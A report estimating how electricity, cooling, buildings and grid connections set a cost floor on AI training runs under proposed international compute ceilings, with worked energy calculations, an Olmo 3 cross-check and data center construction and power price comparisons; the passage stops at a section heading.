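# Electricity, grid connections and buildings as a floor on the cost of training AI

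## What a training run pays for, and what a cost floor would mean

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. A large group of computers works through a body of data, mostly text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts that data well. Nearly all of this work is simple arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The size of a run is its total number of FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) call this total the run's training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures speed.

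*What you need to know about AI energy use*, by Ostrovsky of the research group Epoch AI, puts recent runs by leading companies at around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, one such run would take about 400 million years. Companies finish in a practical time by spreading the work over hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation. Below, "chip" means an accelerator, and the usual reference model is Nvidia's H100.

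Researchers disagree about what to include in the total. Developers first train a model on the bulk of the data (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Scholefield and colleagues (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that others would also count post-training, and even the computation used to run the finished model. None of these totals includes failed experiments, which are a substantial expense. Ostrovsky reports that in Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run took less than a quarter of spending on research computing. The price of one run therefore understates what a newcomer would spend learning to do it.

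### Why a fixed ceiling gets cheaper to reach

A compute ceiling is a fixed upper limit, in FLOP, on the computation a single training run may use. Each generation of chips offers more computing speed per dollar of hardware (its price-performance), so the same number of FLOP costs less every year, and more states and firms can afford to train at the ceiling. A late entrant is a state or firm that wants to train a model at the ceiling but has not yet done so.

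Suppose a run at the ceiling costs $100 million today, $80 million of it for chips and $20 million for power and buildings. (These figures are invented.) If the chip bill halves every two years and nothing else changes, the run costs $30 million after six years, and two-thirds of that is for power and buildings. Even if the chips were free, the run would still cost $20 million, which is its cost floor.

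The people who design such agreements have reason to care whether the floor exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement methods, points out that as hardware improves, the same amount of computation fits into smaller facilities, which are harder to find. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that cheats in secret needs to reach the frontier where development stopped, and the less time the other side has to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months. Matched safety research that both sides can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures are specific to the example, but a floor under the cost of computing ought to slow the loss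 of response time.

Better algorithms pose a separate problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Better algorithms don't change the price of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they make a model trained with that much computation more capable, which gives governments a reason to lower the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling would also lower the cost floor.

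### The ceilings people have proposed

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty adds a ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

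Other proposals set higher thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their supply that would block training runs past a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list that threshold as 10²⁵ in their survey. They list 10²⁷ for both *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025).

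| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Approval, licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none listed | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ |

If the speed limits in the last column cover all the hardware in a run, they set a minimum time for training. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, it takes under four months. Under *A Narrow Path*, few developers would therefore reach the stated ceiling, because the speed limit would stop them first.

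A "fixed" ceiling isn't necessarily permanent either. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) left states to agree on the level. Scholefield and colleagues note that Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil wanted the parties to review it at least once a year.

None of this is close to becoming law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals of this kind as conceptual or in early negotiation. The MIRI draft appeared in an AAAI proceedings volume in July 2026, and in that version Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still concede that the political will is missing.

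The newer proposals of 2026 mostly don't specify a number of FLOP. Barnett keeps the structure of the MIRI regime and leaves the level open. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development; their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the banned systems by what they can do. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won the midterm elections, though President Trump still opposes broad restrictions. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He set no level, according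 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Limits on ability may well be better policy, but unlike a limit in FLOP, they can't be converted into megawatts.

Existing laws use similar-looking thresholds to impose extra duties, not to forbid training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. A developer that crosses it must notify the government or share safety tests, and may then continue. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) traces the history of these thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced one in 2023,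 and President Trump revoked the order. California's governor vetoed a bill containing another. The European Union's AI Act is still in place and imposes more duties on firms that pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

Whether a ceiling on training compute is high or low depends on what companies have already trained. GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figure, twenty times the MIRI limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with capabilities near the frontier, took about 4×10²⁴ according to Scher and colleagues, and would also have been illegal under that limit. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. A late entrant training at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ is therefore repeating what others did years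 ago, probably on better chips. At 10²⁷, it would be attempting a run about ten times the size of a recent frontier run.

### What the money buys

The hardware bill covers the chips, the servers that hold them, and the switches and cables that let thousands of chips work on one model. The servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. This report counts servers and networking as chip-side hardware because operators buy and replace them together with the chips.

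Non-chip costs are the land and building, the cooling equipment, the grid connection (a substation, transformers and lines to the site) and the electricity. Developers often spend a great deal on staff too, but salaries don't depend on how many megawatts a run uses, so the calculations here exclude them unless stated otherwise. A developer that rents its chips pays for the chips, buildings and power in a single hourly price. Scher and colleagues price past runs at rental rates, which is reasonable for estimating a total but doesn't show how much goes to chips and how much to power.

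Power, measured in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), is the total it uses over time. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 MW, which comes to about 240 MWh over a day. The electricity bill depends on the megawatt-hours, while the size of the building, the cooling plant and the grid connection depends on the megawatts. For a given type of chip, the ceiling more or less fixes the megawatt-hours but not the megawatts, since a developer can use twice as many chips for half as long.

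IT power is what the servers and network equipment draw. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by its IT power, and it measures how much cooling and electrical losses add. With a PUE of 1.14, a site with 10 MW of IT power draws 11.4 MW in total, and cooling and losses account for only 12% of that. Ostrovsky writes that the chips take less than half of an AI data center's power and that cooling takes a significant share of the rest. Either the sites he has in mind have a higher PUE, or most of the rest goes to other parts inside the servers.

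Load factor is average power divided by the rated maximum, so a 10 MW site that averages 8 MW has a load factor of 80%. Compute utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves; Scher and colleagues assume 50%. A site can have a high load factor and low compute utilization, because chips that are waiting for data still use electricity. Energy efficiency is the amount of useful computation per unit of energy, measured in FLOP per joule (a joule is one watt for one second). A chip that performs 5×10¹⁴ useful operations a second on 1,000 watts gets 5×10¹¹ FLOP from each joule.

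The last difficulty is adding up money that falls due at different times. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a typical one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The first figure is a capital outlay and the second is a yearly bill, and dividing one by the other says little about the cost of a run. The usual remedy is to turn the outlay into an annualized cost, the level yearly payment that covers both the asset and the cost of capital over its life. For an outlay K, a life of n years and a cost of capital r,

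annualized cost = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

At an 8% cost of capital, a $10 million building that lasts 20 years costs about $1.0 million a year, while $10 million of chips replaced after five years cost $2.5 million a year. A construction budget that adds up purchase prices therefore overstates the building's share of the annual cost.

### Three different claims about a floor

The phrase "power is a floor" covers at least three claims, and evidence for one is often no help with another. A short formula keeps them apart. Let C be the ceiling in FLOP, h the chip-side hardware cost per FLOP, e the FLOP a site gets from each joule it draws, and n the non-chip cost per joule, with electricity, building, cooling and connection all included. Then

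cost of a run = C × (h + n/e), and the cost floor = C × n/e.

**Non-chip items are a large share of the cost.** This claim is about the size of n/e relative to h today. An itemized budget for a real data center would help test it, provided the outlays are annualized and networking is counted as a chip cost. The price of electricity alone would not be enough. Ostrovsky argues that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power, because energy is cheap next to hardware. That may be right about the electricity bill, but concrete, chillers and transformers could still cost a lot.

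**Non-chip items do not get cheaper over time.** Whether this holds depends on trends in n, which follows electricity tariffs, construction costs and equipment prices, and in e, the work chips do per joule. If e rises each year, a run at the same ceiling needs less energy and a smaller site, so the floor falls even if electricity and construction prices never do. In the invented example above, a doubling of e every three years would bring the $20 million for power and buildings down to $5 million after six years. The whole run would then cost $15 million, a third of it for power and buildings. If price-performance improves faster than energy efficiency, power and buildings take a growing share of a shrinking total.

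**Power cannot be bought in time at any price.** The formula doesn't capture this limit because it concerns how much power is available and by when. The relevant measure is time to power, the number of months from project approval until the first chips run on site. It depends on waiting lists for grid connections, delivery times for transformers and turbines, and the use of on-site generation, meaning power that the operator produces at the data center, either permanently or until a grid connection arrives. According to Ostrovsky, who cites a 140 MW data center that xAI brought online in 122 days, AI companies have turned to on-site generation because grid connections held them up.

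That last claim depends heavily on the project's size. Belfield expected a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 to need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide already exceed 10 MW, and a late entrant with modest needs might rent space in one of them. A shortage of gigawatt connections is therefore weak evidence that a 10 MW project would lack power. And since the ceiling determines a run's total energy more than its power draw, an entrant who can get only half the megawatts may still finish the run in twice the time.

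## Turning a compute ceiling into chip-hours, energy and megawatts

Three short calculations turn a ceiling in FLOP into megawatts. Take a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer that owns H100s. The developer needs to know how many chip-hours the run will take, a chip-hour being one chip running for one hour:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × compute utilization × 3,600)

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, gives Nvidia's peak speed for the H100 as 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilization the chip gets through about 1.42×10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 702,000 chip-hours. Energy follows from that:

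energy = chip-hours × facility power per chip

Facility power per chip is everything the site draws, divided by the number of chips. It covers the chip and its share of the server, the network, the cooling and the electrical losses. At 1.4 kW per chip, 702,000 chip-hours use 983,000 kWh, a little under one gigawatt-hour (GWh). Finally:

average power = energy / hours in the run

Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the run averages 455 kW, or 0.455 MW. Dividing the chip-hours by 2,160 gives a cluster of about 325 chips. On these assumptions, the site gets about 2.8×10¹¹ FLOP from each joule, which is the value of e in the cost formula above.

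| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Energy (GWh) | Chips for a 90-day run | Average power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.70 million | 0.98 | 325 | 0.455 |
| 10²⁵ | 7.0 million | 9.8 | 3,250 | 4.55 |
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | 98 | 32,500 | 45.5 |
| 10²⁷ | 702 million | 983 | 325,000 | 455 |
| 10²⁸ | 7.0 billion | 9,830 | 3.25 million | 4,550 |
| 10²⁶, on B200 chips | 31 million | 62 | 14,300 | 29 |

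Raising the ceiling tenfold multiplies the chip-hours, energy and power by ten. The proposals described earlier range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, so the power they would allow varies by a factor of a thousand. A run at 10²⁴ would need only a few server racks, while a run at 10²⁸ would need 4.55 GW. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, and Epoch AI, put the capacity of all AI data centers in the United States at about 5 GW.

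The last row repeats the 10²⁶ case with the B200, the H100's successor, which Nvidia first shipped in late 2024. EPRI lists it as 127% faster than the H100, with a rated power of 1,000 watts instead of 700. Scaling the H100's 1.4 kW by the ratio of rated powers gives 2 kW per B200. As a cross-check, *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings in training clusters, cites an Nvidia specification of 120 kW for a rack of 72 chips of this generation. That is 1.67 kW per chip, or 2 kW with a PUE of 1.2. The same run then takes 37% less energy than on H100s. Older chips are less efficient. EPRI says GPT-4, at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, trained on a cluster drawing 22 MW, while H100s would average about 9 MW for the same compute over 90 days.

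All of these figures assume the chips work with 16-bit numbers. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, and EPRI notes that switching to 8-bit training could in theory double the work done per unit of energy, though perhaps not in practice. A treaty that counts operations without specifying their precision would therefore let some developers reach the ceiling on little more than half the electricity.

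### A test on Olmo 3

Few developers publish enough information to check this method against a real training run, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained a family of open models, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports how much energy the work took. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

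The institute gives no FLOP total for the run, but there is a standard approximation, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, also uses:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, which is a word or a piece of one, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Olmo's main training stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.06×10²⁴ FLOP. The base model's energy figures also include two extra runs on selected data, a stage that taught the model to handle long documents, and two rounds of fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Those add about 0.34 trillion tokens, bringing the total to 1.12×10²⁴ FLOP, just over the strictest proposed ceiling.

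For a run of that size the method predicts 788,000 chip-hours and 1.10 GWh. Morrison and colleagues recorded 1,120,912 chip-hours and 1.51 GWh, so the prediction is 30% too low on chip-hours and 27% too low on energy.

The assumption about power isn't to blame, since 1.51 GWh over 1.12 million chip-hours is 1.35 kW per chip, close to the 1.4 kW in the table. The error comes from utilization. Ettinger and colleagues report about 41% for this model at full speed, when each chip processed 1,960 tokens a second. At that pace the main stage would have taken 779,000 chip-hours. The schedule they describe, 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, comes to 977,000, because it includes crashes, restarts and other interruptions. Morrison and colleagues count still more for the same stage, 1.05 million, and label it as 6 trillion tokens instead of 5.5. It isn't clear which token count goes with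 their hours. Depending on the answer, the base training as a whole averaged between 28% and 31% of peak speed. (A few points of the gap from 41% are bookkeeping, since the rule of six leaves out some of the arithmetic.)

So 40% is fair for a skilled team while everything is working, but too high for a whole run. At 30%, the table's chip-hours, energy and power all rise by a third, and a run at 10²⁶ FLOP would average 61 MW.

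The energy total is partly an estimate, because the institute measured less than half of it. Its engineers logged each chip's power more than once a second, and those readings add up to about 0.73 GWh, an average of 647 watts per chip. Morrison and colleagues then multiplied by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and the network, and by a PUE of 1.2 to cover cooling and losses. The company that hosts the cluster supplied the 1.2. Epoch AI estimated the 1.74 from the specifications of an Nvidia system newer than Olmo's servers.

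Grok-3, a frontier run, is a more relevant test, though possibly not an independent one. EPRI gives the run as roughly 4×10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, possibly for about 120 days, at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. The method predicts 117 days and 140 MW. But xAI hasn't published the FLOP figure, and outside estimates of this kind often start from the number of chips and days. If this one does, the agreement is circular.

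### How much power to allow for each chip

Multiplying an H100's rated power of 700 watts by the chip-hours leaves out the energy used by the rest of the data center. In Epoch AI's breakdown of a modern AI data center at peak operation, the servers use 1.53 times as much power as their chips. Network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4, so the whole site uses 2.44 times as much power as the chips. The chips take about 41% of the site's power, the rest of the servers 22%, other computing equipment 9%, and cooling, lighting and losses 29%. This fits Ostrovsky's remark that chips take less than half.

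These proportions come mostly from design documents, and real sites vary. The 1.4 is also a peak PUE, for the site's heaviest load. Annual averages are lower, and EPRI gives 1.1 to 1.3 for modern AI data centers.

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, makes a version of this mistake. Its energy formula multiplies the chip's rated power by a PUE of 1.3 but leaves out the rest of the server, which gives 0.91 kW per H100. The smallest load in the study, a 150-day run on H100s, therefore peaks at 0.41 MW, rather than the 0.63 MW it would reach at 1.4 kW per chip. The study's conclusion that an ordinary industrial park could supply such a project probably still holds, because the loads are so small. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the same mistake would understate the load by about 160 MW.

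Using the rated power of the whole server overestimates the power it draws during training. A standard server with eight H100s has a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares that rating with measurements from nine training jobs on between one and 64 servers. The data came from Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and from a cloud company's published benchmarks. The highest average for any job was 7.79 kW per server, or 76% of the rating. A 64-server run of a GPT-3-sized language model averaged 7.67 kW per server. A stress test designed to push every processor to its limit reached 8.4 kW, and an idle server drew 1.8 kW.

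Across these jobs, energy estimates based on the server's rated power were off by 37% on average, and those based on the chips' rated power alone were off by 27%. A statistical model that Newkirk and colleagues fitted to the measurements cut the error to about 11%. For a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s running for 90 days, their model gave 49 GWh, compared with 68 GWh using the server's rated power.

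The table below puts these methods side by side for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization.

| Method | Facility power per H100 (kW) | Energy at 10²⁴ FLOP (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's rated power alone | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Chip's rated power × PUE of 1.3 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Measured servers plus site overheads (Newkirk and colleagues) | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Measured chips × 1.74 × 1.2 (Morrison and colleagues) | 1.35 | 0.95 |
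| Capacity per chip in a large cluster (EPRI) | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| Server's rated power plus site overheads | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| Chip's rated power × 2.44 (Epoch AI) | 1.71 | 1.20 |

The two estimates that start from measurements differ by about a fifth. Part of the difference comes from the sites' overheads, and part may come from the multiplier of 1.74. That multiplier implies 1,126 watts of IT power for each of Olmo's chips, whereas the most power-hungry job that Newkirk and colleagues recorded drew 974 watts per chip. If Olmo's servers behaved like theirs, its base training used closer to 1.3 GWh than 1.5. But the largest job in their data ran on 512 chips, and they warn that bigger clusters may behave differently. The 1.4 kW used here is slightly cautious for energy.

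A grid connection has to carry the site's peak, so rated figures are the sensible ones to use for sizing it. Epoch AI rounds its 2.44 multiplier to 2.5 to estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if every chip ran at full power, which it distinguishes from actual consumption. The 32,500 H100s in the 10²⁶ row need a connection of about 49 MW at EPRI's 1.5 kW per chip, or 56 MW with the 2.44 multiplier. A site that size averaging 45.5 MW would have a load factor of 82%.

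"100 MW of AI" can thus mean several things, and utilities also struggle to interpret it. Newkirk and colleagues quote an employee of a Virginia utility who hears such claims and asks "how much demand is that really?" Average power figures also don't show the fast swings that occur when thousands of chips pause together while they exchange results. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 80,000 chips could change its draw by about 24 MW within 20 milliseconds, and similar swings have caused trouble on local grids.

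### What utilization to expect from a newcomer

Utilization varies more than estimates of power per chip, which mostly fall within a factor of two. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56% for a small run on 128 H100s, taking the fastest achievable speed of an H100 to be 794.5 trillion FLOP per second, about 80% of Nvidia's figure. EPRI puts most large runs at 30–40%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for its main training stage when running steadily, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. Teams count operations slightly differently, which could explain small differences between these figures but not the gap between 56% and 18%.

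At 18% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.56 million chip-hours instead of 0.70 million. At 1.4 kW per chip, that is 2.2 GWh, or just over 1 MW for 90 days. The actual increase in energy would be somewhat smaller, because waiting chips draw less power. In one of the Brookhaven jobs, the chips were busy only 36% of the time and the server averaged 4.6 kW instead of nearly 8 kW, so power fell proportionally less than the work done.

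None of these sources covers a state or firm training its first large model. The Olmo team had trained several generations of models before this one and still lost about a quarter of its potential output to interruptions and other causes. For a first-time developer, 40% would be optimistic, and 20–30% seems a better planning assumption. At 25%, the 10²⁴ run needs about 1.6 GWh and 0.73 MW, and the 10²⁷ run needs about 730 MW.

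The method is also less accurate for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results. Developers use this kind of training to produce models that reason at length. At the Allen Institute, one group of chips generated the practice answers while another adjusted the model. Morrison and colleagues found that the second group sat idle about 75% of the time, drawing 130–220 watts per chip. For the large Olmo reasoning model, that group used 27,400 chip-hours to process 18.7 billion tokens, which is only about 4% utilization by the rule of six. This extra training added 0.1 GWh in total to the base model's 1.5 GWh, so assuming 40% utilization throughout would have caused only a small error for Olmo. The error would be larger for developers that do proportionally more reinforcement learning, if the ceiling covers that stage at all.

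### Why a longer run needs fewer megawatts but no less energy

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s uses 98 GWh however long it takes. Over 90 days it needs 32,500 chips and averages 45.5 MW. Over 180 days it needs half as many chips and 22.8 MW, and over a year about 8,000 chips and 11.2 MW.

The Brazil and Mexico study goes further, claiming that longer schedules significantly reduce total consumption. But its formula multiplies chips by days, so it gives no saving for a fixed amount of work unless the smaller cluster also reaches higher utilization. That is possible, since fewer chips have less to communicate. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) offers limited support for such a saving. In its fine-tuning experiments, average power rose in direct proportion to the number of servers, and total energy rose too. However, the larger set-ups used more energy because they made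 more passes through the data, and so did more computation, not because they were less efficient. For a run with a fixed FLOP total, the best assumption is still that energy stays the same whatever the length of the schedule.

Developers have mostly chosen training runs of about three or four months. EPRI gives 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, and the longest run it found among recent large models was Falcon-180B's, at 180 days. It also cites an estimate that nobody should train for more than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods would overtake them. That argument concerns competition at the frontier and has less force for a late entrant that only wants to reach a fixed compute ceiling. Such an entrant is freer to train for longer and draw less power.

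### The work before the final run

The figures above exclude the experiments and failures before the final run. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million chip-hours across the Olmo 3 family, which also includes a 7-billion-parameter model. The final runs took 1.49 million of these. Development took the other 82%, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates for commercial laboratories. The project used about 12.3 GWh, including the energy for generating artificial training data on a government supercomputer, compared with 1.95 GWh for the final runs.

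Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours in the main training stage and 97.5% in the next stage, where the team tried many data mixtures. The same group's earlier work had put development at about half the total. The group attributes the rise to the number of separate stages in training a modern model, each of which needs its own experiments.

Development work adds more to a late entrant's energy use than to the megawatts it needs. Suppose a newcomer has the 325 H100s needed to train at 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and needs as much development compute relative to the final training run as the Allen Institute did. The whole project then takes 3.9 million chip-hours and 5.5 GWh, and the same cluster, still drawing 0.455 MW, would need about 17 months to finish it. That proportion may well be too high for someone repeating known work. The institute was comparing methods and building several models,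 and it has since published its data, code and training settings, so a newcomer could reuse them and skip many of the experiments.

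## Pricing the electricity, cooling, building and grid connection

Builders quote data center costs in dollars per watt of IT power. At $10 per watt, or $10 million per megawatt, a building that can supply 50 MW to its servers costs $500 million. A site of that size could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s in about 90 days.

The consultancy Turner & Townsend publishes a yearly index of these prices. Its *Data centre construction cost trends* (2025) gives the 2025–26 figures for American, European and Japanese cities. iAfrica's *AI Data Centre Rush Raises Alarm Over Construction Supply Chain* and Ngo's *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* (2025) add others. The 2026–27 prices come from *الإمارات بين الأسواق الخمسة الأقل تكلفة لبناء مراكز البيانات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, and from UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose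 13% in 2026*.

| Market | 2025–26 index ($ per watt) | 2026–27 index ($ per watt) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 15.2 | – |
| Singapore | 14.5 | – |
| Silicon Valley | 13.3 | 15.01 |
| Kuala Lumpur | 11.37 | – |
| Dallas | – | 10.51 |
| Lagos | 10.50 | – |
| Madrid | 10.0 | – |
| Atlanta | 9.9 | – |
| Nairobi | 9.74 | – |
| United Arab Emirates | – | 9.20 |
| Mumbai | – | 6.83 |
| Shanghai | 6.12 | 5.79 |

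These prices are for an air-cooled building built for a large cloud company, with 30–50 MW of IT power in the older index and 60 MW in the newer one. They cover the structure, the electrical and cooling equipment, and the contractor's fees. The firm's *Methodology* (2025) excludes land, utility works, site preparation and professional fees, so a developer's total bill is higher.

Most of the variation between countries comes from construction work, because manufacturers sell the equipment at similar prices almost everywhere. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) puts construction at $6.7 million per MW in Spain and $8.5 million in Britain, while the equipment that owners buy themselves costs between $3.5 million and $3.8 million across Europe. China is an exception, with cheaper equipment as well. A guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield gives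 a higher figure for mainland China than the index does. TechNode Global reports it as $7.1 million per MW, less than half the $16 million for Japan.

The first builders in a country may pay extra. Lagos was the seventh most expensive market when it entered the index in 2024, because developers there had to set up supply chains from nothing. A year later it had dropped to 27th.

### Land, building and electrical equipment

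Land is a small part of the budget. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* summarizes Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 guide for the United States and Canada, which puts the full cost of a new data center, excluding chips, at $8.9–23.3 million per MW. Land accounts for 7% of that, or roughly $0.6–1.6 million per MW.

The price of land for a data center can include part of the cost of the grid connection, because developers pay more for sites with access to power. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) describes a widening gap in value between sites with power and sites without it. CoStar News' *Prices for land with power access jump 51%* (2026) reports that increase for the main American markets.

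The building's structure and interior account for 9–14% of construction cost in Turner & Townsend's American projects, or a little over $1 million per MW. Electrical equipment and its installation account for about half. Transformers lower the voltage of the incoming supply, and switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers) distributes the power and cuts off faults. Uninterruptible power supplies, which are mostly batteries, keep the servers running until the backup generators start.

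The broker Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $35 billion including chips, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Generators and turbines make up about 6% of that ($2.1 million per MW), transformers 5% ($1.75 million), uninterruptible power supplies 4% ($1.4 million) and cooling equipment 4% ($1.4 million). Bernstein puts the total cost per server rack at $5.9 million, of which all the physical infrastructure accounts for $2.5 million. On that proportion, everything except the computing hardware costs about $14.8 million per MW.

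### Air or liquid cooling

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Air-cooled buildings blow chilled air through the servers, and liquid-cooled ones pump coolant to metal plates on the chips. H100 servers can run on air, but Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks need liquid cooling.

In Turner & Townsend's American data, a liquid-cooled building costs 7–10% more than an air-cooled one with the same IT power. If the air-cooled building costs $10 million per MW, cooling and other mechanical work costs $2.2 million of that, and the structure and interior cost $1.4 million. In the liquid-cooled building, mechanical work costs about $3.6 million, while the structure and interior cost about $1 million because the same servers fit into less space.

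Even so, the building that costs more per MW is probably cheaper overall for a training run. B200s use 37% less energy than H100s for the same FLOP, so the site can be less than two-thirds the size. Even at an 8.5% higher price per MW, it costs about a third less. A late entrant that can only get older chips spends less on cooling but more on everything else.

McKinsey notes that hot places such as Singapore need more intensive cooling, which raises PUE. For a site with 50 MW of IT power running at 80% load, each extra 0.1 of PUE uses another 35 GWh a year, which costs about $2.9 million at the average American price given below.

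### The substation, the line and the tariff

A large site needs a line connecting it to the grid and its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage from the high-voltage lines. Turner & Townsend and KPMG exclude the cost of these from their figures because it depends so heavily on location. A suitable line may run beside the plot or be 20 km away. Epoch AI estimates the cost from the number and size of the transformers, using unit costs from the grid operator for the central United States.

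For a 50 MW site, an allowance of $10–40 million for the grid connection seems reasonable, though this is an assumption, not a price quote. Every $10 million adds 20 cents per watt, or about 2% of the construction cost. The connection would cost about as much as the electrical equipment inside the building only if it were unusually long or the grid were unusually weak. Data cables cost much less. Vabson, Za'ter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal County-Level Siting of Data Centers in the United States*, cite $40,000–75,000 per kilometer for underground fiber.

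Once the site is running, the utility charges for each kWh and usually for the customer's peak demand too. Analysts combine these charges into one average price. Epoch AI averages the US government's 2024 industrial prices for each state, weighted by the number of data center projects there, and gets 8.34 cents per kWh. Rabobank's *The sprint* puts grid power for data centers at 9.0–9.5 cents.

McKinsey's comparison of 100 MW sites in five countries allows a rough estimate for two other places. It finds that building and running a site costs about $200 per MWh of energy used in Beijing and Shanghai, and that utilities account for 55% of this. That implies about 11 cents per kWh. Electricity in London costs 1.9 times as much, so about 21 cents. (The utilities figure may include some water, which would make both estimates slightly too high.)

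A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would use 98 GWh, which would cost about $8 million at Epoch AI's average American electricity price, $11 million in Shanghai and $20 million in London. A run at the strictest proposed ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, costs about $200,000 to power even in London. Cheap electricity doesn't guarantee a cheap run. McKinsey points out that export controls keep the best chips out of China, and that less efficient chips can cancel out China's cost advantage.

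### Making power on site

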